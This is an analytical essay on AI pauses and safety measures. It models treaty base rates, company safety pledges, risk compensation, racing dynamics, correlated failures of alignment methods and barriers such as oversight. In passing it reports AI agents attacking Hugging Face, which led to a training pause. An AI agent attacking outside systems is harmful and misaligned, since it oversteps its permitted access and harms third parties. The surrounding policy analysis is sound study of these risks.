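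In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% inside it, which gives the treaty an efficacy of 83%. They treated each country in each year as one observation and matched members with non-members that looked equally likely to ratify the treaty, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the think tank CSIS.

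Fuhrmann and Lupu used matching because countries choose whether to join the treaty. Even if the treaty had no effect, the two rates they estimated would appear if 66.5% of non-members and 11.4% of members wanted weapons, and those countries pursued them in 10% of years while the rest never did. Matching removes some of this bias, but governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so no model can fully account for them. CSIS still considers this the most credible statistical estimate, and hidden differences would have to be large to reverse the result. If they explained half of the gap, the treaty's efficacy would still be 71%. Earlier studies were less favourable. Of 13, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed or insignificant results.

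An agreement among several countries is insecure even at 83% efficacy. If each of five members independently has a 1.14% chance of breaking away each year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 44%. At the non-members' rate it would be about 97%, so the treaty still helps a great deal.

### Choosing the cases to compare

The base rate for an AI pause depends heavily on which past cases are counted. Success looks rare among the security treaties in the 2022 synthesis but common among national nuclear weapons programmes. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries started or considered roughly 31 to 38 such programmes and abandoned most. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 71% and 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal.

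That rate is less reassuring for AI than it seems, because some failures are tolerable with nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If five countries or companies could build it, and each independently had a 73% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is only 21%.

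Many relevant cases are also missing from the record. Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember dangerous new weapons better than weapons nobody built. His examples include a proposed 10-gigaton nuclear bomb and radiological "death dust". Elsewhere he mentions a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter criterion, looking for cases in which someone gave up substantial value to avoid harm to others. Its researchers pick promising examples to study, so their collection can show that such restraint happens, and how, but it can't give a success rate without a count of the temptations people gave in to.

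Failed proposals are missing too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson scholars draw for AI is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Counting only signed agreements overestimates the chance that a proposed agreement will be signed. It has less effect on the estimate of how well agreements hold, which covers only those that were adopted. The unrecorded cases Maas has in mind don't help much with that estimate either, because most involved a decision by one government rather than an agreement.

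Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern agreements and concluded that success depends on desirability (a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems) and feasibility. For AI, the most useful features for comparing cases seem to be how much money is at stake, how many actors have to comply and how easily others can detect a breach.

| Restriction | Money at stake | Who had to comply | Detecting a breach |
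|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Little at the time | A small research community | Hard before publication |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Little, but great military value | Three governments | Easy for large explosions in the air |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little | Nearly all governments | Very hard |
| Montreal Protocol | Moderate, with substitutes | Few producers, then all governments | Fairly easy |
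| Pause in frontier AI | Very large | A few companies and governments | Easy for large training runs, hard for research |

An AI pause should be easier than most treaties because it has fewer participants, but harder because far more money is at stake. Maas lists features that contributed to past restraint and are weak or absent in AI, including a long development path with no profitable products along the way. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that few, if any, past technologies could have raised output tenfold, so there is almost no record of regulating one. Governments also cannot single out AI as they did landmines or missiles because, as Scharre and Lamberth note, it has countless civilian uses.

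Violations of an AI pause may not stay easy to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which governments move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production and restrict research that would undermine the regime. Research is easier to hide than a data centre, as the Soviet biologists showed, and better algorithms shrink the training runs that inspectors look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has historically fallen threefold each year. A pause that is initially about as easy to verify as the nuclear test moratorium could therefore become harder to verify, more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

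### Promises by AI companies

The closest comparison for a voluntary pause is AI companies' own promises. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without that pledge.

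Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation for the change, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had adopted the pledge voluntarily but kept it for only 29 months. Because it never announced a pause under the pledge, there is little evidence about whether it would have obeyed it when doing so required a great sacrifice. By July 2026 the company had revised the new policy four more times, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

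The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. Some of those changes may have corrected thresholds that were badly placed when companies knew less about the risks. But a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can revise it at any time.

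Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 after dangerous incidents, even though the old pledge was not in force. Companies may find it easier to stop for a few weeks over a problem they have just seen than to keep an open-ended commitment while rivals continue. If so, a short coordinated pause has better prospects than a long unilateral one, though the evidence is only a handful of cases from a single year.

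### Putting a base rate into the formula

Let h be the chance that a pause holds until its planned end, and E its efficacy if it does. If a pause that collapses removes none of the risk, the efficacy is

e = h × E.

A $5 trillion pause that removes 30% of the risk breaks even at a baseline risk of about 0.5%, with stakes of $3.3 quadrillion. If it has only a 50% chance of holding, its efficacy drops to 15% and the break-even probability doubles to 1%. The formula can also be solved for the smallest chance of holding that justifies the pause:

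h* = C / (p × E × L).

At a baseline risk of 5%, the pause needs about a 10% chance of holding to be justified. At 1%, it needs about a 51% chance. Someone who thinks the risk is high can therefore support an agreement that will probably collapse, while someone with a lower estimate needs a more reliable one.

These figures assume that the pause costs the full amount even if it fails. If a failed pause collapsed halfway through and cost half as much, the average cost would be $3.75 trillion and the break-even probability about 0.76%. But a collapse could also set off a race like the burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, making a failed pause worse than no pause.

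The planned length of a pause matters because each extra year adds a risk that the agreement will collapse. If that risk is 10% a year, a two-year pause has an 81% chance of lasting its full term and a ten-year pause has a 35% chance. To have the same efficacy as the two-year pause, the ten-year pause therefore has to remove more than twice as much of the risk of catastrophe when it holds.

The chance that governments adopt the pause enters differently. If that chance is a, the expected benefit is a × p × e × L and the expected cost is a × C. The a cancels, so the break-even probability is the same whether adoption is likely or almost impossible. A legislator deciding how to vote can ignore the odds of the bill passing. (The cancelling is not exact if the mere prospect of a pause changes behaviour. The United States fitted 37 nuclear tests into the seven weeks before its moratorium began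 in 1958.)

Campaigners have to spend their money whether or not they win. If a campaign costs A and raises the chance of adoption by d, it is worth funding when

d × (p × e × L − C) > A.

Suppose a $100 million campaign raises the chance of adoption by 0.1 percentage points, the pause has an efficacy of 15%, and the baseline risk is 5%. The campaign's efficacy is 0.1% of 15%, or 0.015%. The pause would bring $24.75 trillion in benefits at a cost of $5 trillion, so the campaign's expected net benefit is about $20 billion. The campaign would break even if it raised the chance of adoption by 1 in 200,000, although nobody could measure an effect that small. If the baseline risk were 0.9%, the pause would cost more than its benefits were worth, so a successful campaign would do harm.

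According to the treaty proposal itself, the American and Chinese governments are not worried enough to agree to a halt, so the chance of adoption is currently low. The relevant figure for a campaigner is d, the change in that chance, which can rise sharply when politics shifts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a 2021 study of the years just after 1945, when influential people seriously considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed, but a year earlier there had been nothing to negotiate about.

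## Safety measures that may raise the risk

A pause in AI development that ends in a race may have negative efficacy, raising the risk it is supposed to lower. Some drugs for irregular heartbeats had this effect in heart attack survivors, increasing the risk of death they were meant to reduce.

When e is negative, no level of risk justifies the measure, even though every probability is above the negative break-even value given by C / (e × L). The benefit, p × e × L, is negative at every baseline risk, so the measure does harm even if it is free, and it does more harm when the risk is higher. A measure that raises the risk by a tenth of its baseline value adds 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is 1%, and two points if it is 20%.

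More often, nobody is sure of the sign. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of removing 10% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 10%. Its expected efficacy is

0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10% = 2%.

If a $1 trillion measure has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10% and a 40% chance of raising it by 10%, and $3.3 quadrillion is at stake, the measure breaks even at a baseline risk of about 1.5%. That is five times the 0.3% needed if the measure were certain to cut the risk by 10%. At a baseline risk of 1%, the measure would need at least a 65% chance of helping to be justified, and at 10% it would need about 51.5%. If it were as likely to raise the risk as to cut it, it would not be justified at any baseline risk.

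### Safety research that speeds up AI

Research that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them easier to sell. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has people compare a model's answers and trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about AI risk helped develop it, partly as a step towards supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

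Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a critical history of this work in *What just happened?* (2026). At OpenAI, RLHF led to InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. Some safety researchers also worked on WebGPT because they thought a model that could look things up on the internet would be more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

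In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, defends the work. He argues that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have tried RLHF anyway. Ngo finds this hard to believe. He cites OpenAI's report that its graders preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Another researcher warned him, however, that the small model had probably overfitted to the graders' tastes.

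If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers only made it arrive sooner. But arriving sooner can matter, and the pause model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose other safety work halves the transition risk every ten years. Bringing superhuman AI forward by a year then raises that risk by about 7%. A research result that removes 1% of the risk does net harm if it brings superhuman AI forward by more than about 53 days. If safety work halves the risk every two years, the limit is 11 days. (Both limits ignore state risk, which would make acceleration less harmful.)

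An advance that brings chatbots forward by a year may bring superhuman AI forward by much less if the supply of chips, or something else, limits progress. Some researchers also argued that faster progress now would leave less of an overhang later. Ngo objects that people have used this argument to defend speeding up one input to AI progress after another, each time assuming that some other input would remain scarce.

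### Taking more risk once protected

People may respond to protection by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In the classic study, Sam Peltzman (1975) analysed the safety devices that the US government required in new cars. He concluded that risk compensation offset virtually all of the protection and that the rules had not reduced road deaths. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) understates this finding, saying that more aggressive driving cancelled some of the protection.

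Later evidence on car safety measures is more favourable. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. The evidence from car safety therefore supports the claim that a safety measure can achieve less than engineers predict, but it is weak evidence that such measures usually backfire.

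The size of the response needed to cancel a measure is easy to calculate. If a safeguard removes a share e of the danger from each risky action, and people take k more of those actions as a proportion of what they did before, the remaining risk is (1 − e) × (1 + k) of the original. The gain disappears when

k = e / (1 − e).

A safeguard that removes 90% of the danger still helps unless people take ten times as many risks, but one that removes 10% does harm if they take more than about 11% extra. It therefore takes less additional risk-taking to make a weak safeguard harmful.

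An AI developer that trusts its monitoring might similarly give its agents more access to computers and money. No one seems to have measured how strongly developers respond in this way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the seat belt argument to AI, recommends regulation that helps those who control and deploy AI to perceive risks and act on them. Such measures should be less prone to risk compensation, because they make the danger more visible without encouraging people to feel protected.

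### False assurance from a passed audit

An audit can raise the risk if people trust the result more than they should. Suppose 20 of every 100 new AI systems are dangerous and auditors catch two of them. Of the 98 that pass, 18 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only from 20% to 18.4%. If customers treat a pass as proof of safety, and their use of the systems in places where they could do harm grows by more than 11%, audits increase the total danger. If auditors catch eight of the 20, that use has to grow by 67% to cancel the benefit.

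Airlines relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had missed a fatal fault. This is evidence that a pass can be wrong, but not that certification made flying more dangerous, since an airliner with no review might have had more faults. There also seems to be no measured case of an AI audit raising risk. Tests with planted faults would help here too, because customers could see how unreliable a weak auditor's pass is.

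Companies can also rely too much on one another's checks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for customers. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. If a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the specialist alone, the developer can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

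An example from their simplest model shows how regulation can lower safety. Revenue is four times the final safety level and is split equally between the developer and the specialist. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit, so the final level is 2 and the developer earns 4 − 1 = 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach 1.6, the developer can earn 3.2 by adding nothing, because the specialist still makes a small profit by doing all the work. Both firms stay in the market, and the final safety level falls from 2 to 1.6. A rule that also requires the developer to add one unit restores the level of 2.

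Laufer and colleagues find that this backfire occurs in a wide range of settings, and that suitable standards for both firms can improve safety and performance. The American state laws on frontier AI apply to developers, so they should be less prone to this problem than laws that regulate only uses of AI.

### Safety work that makes racing more attractive

When companies compete, a safety breakthrough can give them a reason to build more dangerous systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore this possibility. In its model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and gain a bigger advantage over its rivals.

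Suppose a system of capability level 5 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a level 6 system has a 20% chance, and competing companies will accept a risk of up to 10%. A breakthrough then halves both risks. The companies could stay at level 5 and face a 5% risk, but each fears that its rivals will move up, so they all build level 6 systems. The risk remains 10%, which means the breakthrough has an efficacy of zero. But if level 6 is the most anyone can build, and reckless companies are already building it, the breakthrough cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. Safety research may therefore reduce risk most when companies are already building the most capable systems they can with little regard for safety.

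*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, says that competition can completely erode the benefit of a breakthrough. It adds that a net increase in risk is possible in the model but "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires restrictive assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. It finds that if the states are not already using the riskiest versions of the technology, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer.

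The kind of safety progress matters too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, imagine two firms and a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, which rises at a steady rate. If either firm goes beyond the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If neither does, there is no risk. In the simplest case, where the annual risk beyond the threshold is constant, keeping pace with safety together is at least as profitable for the firms as racing together when

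annual disaster risk ≥ (1 − g) × G.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and G is the rate at which profits grow if both firms race. If g is 0.5 and G is 10% a year, the cutoff is 5%. If the disaster risk beyond the threshold is 6% a year, the firms keep pace with safety and face no danger. A measure that cuts this risk to 4% makes racing more profitable, and if the firms then race, their annual risk rises from zero to 4%. Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If it raises g to 0.7, the cutoff drops to 3% and keeping pace becomes more profitable again.

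Whether the firms race depends on what each expects the other to do, as well as on profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may race even when safety progress is very fast, and that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a racing model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading American AI companies signed in September 2026. In that model, the accord does not slow the race because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

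*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an online essay, argues that without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones carry on and take the lead. Suppose the risk is 10% if a cautious company builds superhuman AI first and 30% if a reckless one does, and each is equally likely to be first, so the overall risk is 20%. If new safeguards cut the cautious company's risk to 8% but reduce its chance of being first to 40%, the overall risk rises to 21.2%. The essay calls the assumption that safety slows companies down perhaps the weakest part of the case. If safeguards make a product more reliable, customers may prefer it, as the history of RLHF suggests.

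In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and participants also responded to what their opponents had done. The experiment supports the claim that competition changes how people treat safety, but it did not test whether better safety technology makes them race harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more careful competitor does not reliably improve safety unless that competitor is much more safety-conscious than its rivals.

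### The climbing argument

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures could be dangerous even if nobody races or takes extra risks. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now, she breaks a few bones, but if she falls from higher up, she may die. It would be irresponsible to give her the chalk. They apply the same reasoning to AI, with power in place of height:

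1. *Certain failure.* An AI safety failure will happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. *Comparison.* We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
4. *Common decency.* If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

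It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant must decide which premise to reject. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time.

Failure may not be certain if safety can improve fast enough, but the required pace is demanding. Suppose an unprotected AI system would certainly fail early and kill a million people, while a protected one might fail later and kill 100 million. Protection reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance of failure below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good, since every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires more precision as the target shrinks, while doing damage requires none. Even if safety and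 danger grew at the same rate, a temporary lapse would eventually let danger get ahead.

These are reasons to expect some failure, and a disaster that kills 10,000 people is much more plausible than an AI catastrophe. But these reasons do not show that failure is certain. If there is a good chance that AI never fails badly, a measure that raises that chance can be worth having even though it makes the failures that still happen worse.

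A small or medium failure could plausibly be worse if it came later, but there may be a limit to how much damage a failure can do. If the first failure of an unprotected system would kill everyone, a later one could hardly be deadlier, and the delay would give people extra years of life. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people indefinitely. They accept that if damage does have a limit, the argument applies only below it.

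The premise also fails if safety measures reduce the damage from an eventual failure. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with them could be a great idea. They are less hopeful about measures that only limit damage, because harm is harder to undo than to cause and deaths can't be reversed.

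The comparison with a climber holds only if AI keeps getting more powerful while the safety measure is in place. A pause keeps AI at its present level of power, and a regulator that refuses a licence stops one system from becoming more powerful. The argument therefore counts much more strongly against measures that allow development to continue, such as monitoring or RLHF, than against measures that stop it. It can still apply to a pause if the pause breaks down and developers then race faster.

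Minimising the size of the first failure is not always the right goal. In an example Cappelen and colleagues discuss, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger but saves 2,000 lives. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. By that reasoning, letting the village be destroyed saves more lives on average if it raises the town's chance of survival by more than 1 in 15.

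The argument depends on how much people learn from small disasters. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A larger accident might produce a longer halt, though if developers resume within weeks, preventing a small accident gives up little protection against later ones. But Cappelen and colleagues also worry that AI which seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes dangerous sooner.

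The principle of common decency, that we shouldn't make things worse, is hard to reject. Break-even analysis relies on it too, since nobody should adopt a measure whose expected benefit is negative. But deciding whether a safety measure makes things worse requires counting all its effects. If the measure delays an AI's failure, for example, the AI could cure diseases in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues consider such benefits too speculative to rely on, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

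### Acting when the sign is uncertain

In a 2026 online discussion of the value of AI safety careers, one reader said an estimate's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. The estimate's author suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff removes 10% of the risk and a 10% chance that it adds 10%, for an expected efficacy of 8%. The reader thought that adjusting the inputs mattered less than understanding the problem, and advised people not to start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it.

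A theory of how past safety work did harm can change which project a person chooses, whereas a 10% allowance for harm only lowers the estimated value of every project. Someone who thinks RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable might study failures that matter only in much more powerful systems. Someone who worries about uneven adoption might work on regulation that binds every company. Ngo suggests further safeguards against self-deception, such as choosing as if for many other people and stating publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, so that others can see when events disprove them.

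This caution can hinder safety work. Christiano warns that a community that avoided every problem useful to AI companies, and perhaps all engineering, would have trouble putting later safety ideas into practice. In a discussion of his position, one participant argued that refusing such work would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. A commenter on Ngo's essay described a research group that, in early 2023, thought of ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning, and chose not to publish them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and received almost no credit for what it had held back.

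Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how likely the measure is to help. Suppose a $1 trillion measure would either remove or add 10% of a 10% baseline risk, and that waiting would reveal which but halve the benefit if the measure turned out to help. If the chance of help is 60%, acting now has an expected net benefit of $5.6 trillion and waiting has one of $9.3 trillion. If the chance is 90%, acting now is worth $25.4 trillion and waiting about $14 trillion. The two options are equal at about 67%. Waiting is better than acting now only if it produces evidence about whether the measure helps. If the delay revealed nothing and the measure with a 60% chance of helping went ahead anyway, its expected net benefit would drop from $5.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion.

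## Combining several measures

Governments rarely have to choose just one precaution. They could fund research, license developers and pause development for a time, and it is tempting to add up what each would achieve. Suppose a research programme and a licensing law would each halve the risk of catastrophe. Adding their efficacies gives 100%, as if no risk remained. But the law halves only the risk that the research leaves, so a quarter of the risk remains and the two together remove 75%. If measures work independently,

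combined efficacy = 1 − (1 − e1) × (1 − e2),

with another factor for each further measure. For weak measures the result is close to the sum. Efficacies of 2% and 5% combine to 6.9%, but 14% and 30% combine to 39.8% instead of 44%.

Once the research is in place, the law removes only another 25% of the original risk, so its break-even probability doubles:

p* = C / (e2 × (1 − e1) × L).

If each measure costs $1 trillion and the stakes are $3.3 quadrillion, the first measure adopted breaks even at a baseline risk of about 0.06%, and adding the second breaks even at about 0.12%. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, either measure alone has a net benefit of $650 billion, but both together have a net benefit of only $475 billion. The government should therefore adopt only one, and it does not matter which.

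### When measures fail together

Analysts often assume that the effects of different measures are independent. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores the reliability of tests for AI systems, assumes that two mitigations that each halve the likelihood of a problem together reduce it to a quarter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the assumption explicitly and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

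To allow for dependence, suppose that each measure either works, and averts the catastrophe, or fails. Its efficacy is then its chance of working. The chance that both fail is

(1 − e1)(1 − e2) + ρ × √(e1(1 − e1) × e2(1 − e2)),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if two equally reliable measures always fail together. For the research programme and the licensing law, the results are:

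| Correlation between failures | Chance that both fail | Combined efficacy | Break-even probability for adding the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.08% |
| 0 | 25% | 75% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | None, because it adds nothing |

A shared assumption can produce such a correlation. Suppose two alignment methods depend on the same assumption, which has a one in three chance of being false. If it is false, both methods fail. If it is true, each fails a quarter of the time, independently of the other. Each method then fails half the time overall, and both fail 37.5% of the time, as in the row for a correlation of 0.5.

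A third method of the same kind would raise the combined efficacy from 62.5% to only 65.6%. A method that worked just 10% of the time but did not need the assumption would raise it to 66.3%. Adding a weak method that fails for different reasons can therefore help more than adding another strong method of the same kind.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Even a 1% chance that one false assumption defeats all ten raises the chance of total failure to about 1%, a hundred million times higher than under independence. The correlation between any two methods would be only about 0.09, so someone who checked them in pairs might conclude that they were nearly independent.

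To see how much real alignment methods have in common, Dung and Mai checked which of seven conditions could make each of seven methods fail. The three easiest to adopt are RLHF, a version of RLHF in which an AI gives the feedback, and training a strong model with a weaker one. These three share almost all of the failure conditions. They all assume that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it, and that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Six of the seven methods depend on the second assumption.

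Other pairs of measures share fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In theory, each works in nearly all the conditions where the other fails, though both still depend on good behaviour generalising. Dung and Mai recommend research on whether the two can work together, since nobody had yet shown debate working in a leading general-purpose system.

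Dung and Mai's comparison, which they call exploratory, is based on argument rather than experiment. It does not estimate how likely each condition is, so nobody can calculate a correlation from it. It also leaves out monitoring and regulation, which may fail for more varied reasons than training methods do.

Researchers have measured shared failure in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. AI models have the same problem. In a recent study of 224 programming problems, a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

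In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6% of them, about one in 60. If 15 models were each right only half the time and made independent errors, they would all be wrong on about one question in 33,000. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Answering legal questions is very different from preventing a catastrophe, but when several AI systems check the same work, these results count against assuming that their errors are independent.

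*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a conditional probability for each link. An analyst can enter a shared assumption once and connect it to every measure that relies on it. The probabilities would still come largely from expert judgement, but others could see and dispute them.

### Survival stories

Two of the philosophers behind the climbing argument have also used a model of layered protection to estimate the risk itself. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four barriers between humanity and destruction by AI:

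- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

Humanity survives if any one of the four measures holds, so the probability of destruction is the product of their failure rates. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years.

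| View | Scientific obstacles | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to hold as the pessimist does, so their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist's figures are too confident, and that more moderate figures imply a risk of at least 5%. Someone who gives the first two barriers together an 80% chance of holding must still give the other two together a 75% chance to keep the risk at 5%.

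Each percentage in the table is the chance that a barrier holds if all the barriers before it have failed. Multiplying the chances of failure is therefore correct even if the barriers are closely linked. The calculation goes wrong when people judge each barrier on its own. Suppose each barrier has a 50% chance of holding when considered alone, but those after the first have only a 20% chance once the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%, about four times the moderate optimist's figure. If all four always failed together, it would be 50%.

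Some dependence between the barriers seems likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four barriers as structurally independent, but accept that the challenges to safe goals and to oversight overlap. For example, if AI systems are in conflict with humanity, they will be harder to align and to control.

A safety measure can also strengthen one barrier and weaken another. In a scenario they describe, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. On the moderate optimist's figures, technology that raised the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 60% would cut the risk from 6.25% to 5%, an efficacy of 20%. But if preventing accidents also lowered the chance of a ban from 50% to 37.5%, the risk would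 return to 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing one accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and it avoids real harm. They also suggest that a near miss might prompt a ban, in which case a safeguard that stopped the disaster but left the danger visible could strengthen both barriers.

### Measures that need each other

Some measures, which economists call complements, achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. A licence, for example, is of little use if the regulator has no test that can identify a dangerous system, and even a good test has little effect if nobody has to act on the result.

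The earlier licensing example reached an efficacy of 14% with detection at 40% and correction at 50%. If poor tests cut detection to 3%, the licence removes only about 1% of the risk. With good tests but no licence, if developers correct only 4% of the dangerous systems that the tests reveal, the tests also remove about 1%. The independence formula would then give a combined efficacy of about 2%, but the true figure is 14%.

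Suppose the licence and the tests cost $100 billion each and the baseline risk is 0.1%. Either one alone brings a benefit of about $35 billion, so it fails a cost-benefit test. Together they cost $200 billion and bring a benefit of $462 billion. A legislature that voted on each separately, assuming the other would not pass, would reject both.

A pause and research funding can also depend on each other in this way. In the earlier model, a two-year pause has an efficacy of about −1% if safety work halves the transition risk only every 50 years, and about 9% if it does so every ten years. If extra funding brings about the faster rate and superhuman AI is otherwise imminent, the funding alone achieves almost nothing because there is no time to use it, and the pause alone does slight harm. If superhuman AI is still many years away, research can reduce the risk without a pause, and the two measures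 depend on each other much less.

Dung and Mai see a similar link between research and politics. Two of the methods with the fewest failure conditions are also among the most costly to adopt. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into simpler ones for AI systems to learn from. Private companies are unlikely to use either method if doing so would make them fall behind competitors, so the research may need public money or political action before it can reduce risk.

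A government choosing between packages of complementary measures needs to know only the efficacy of each package, so it does not have to use Shapley values to divide credit among the measures in a package.

### Choosing among several catastrophes

The same difficulty arises when measures address separate dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society can be right not to avert a catastrophe even if averting it would be worth the cost when considered alone.

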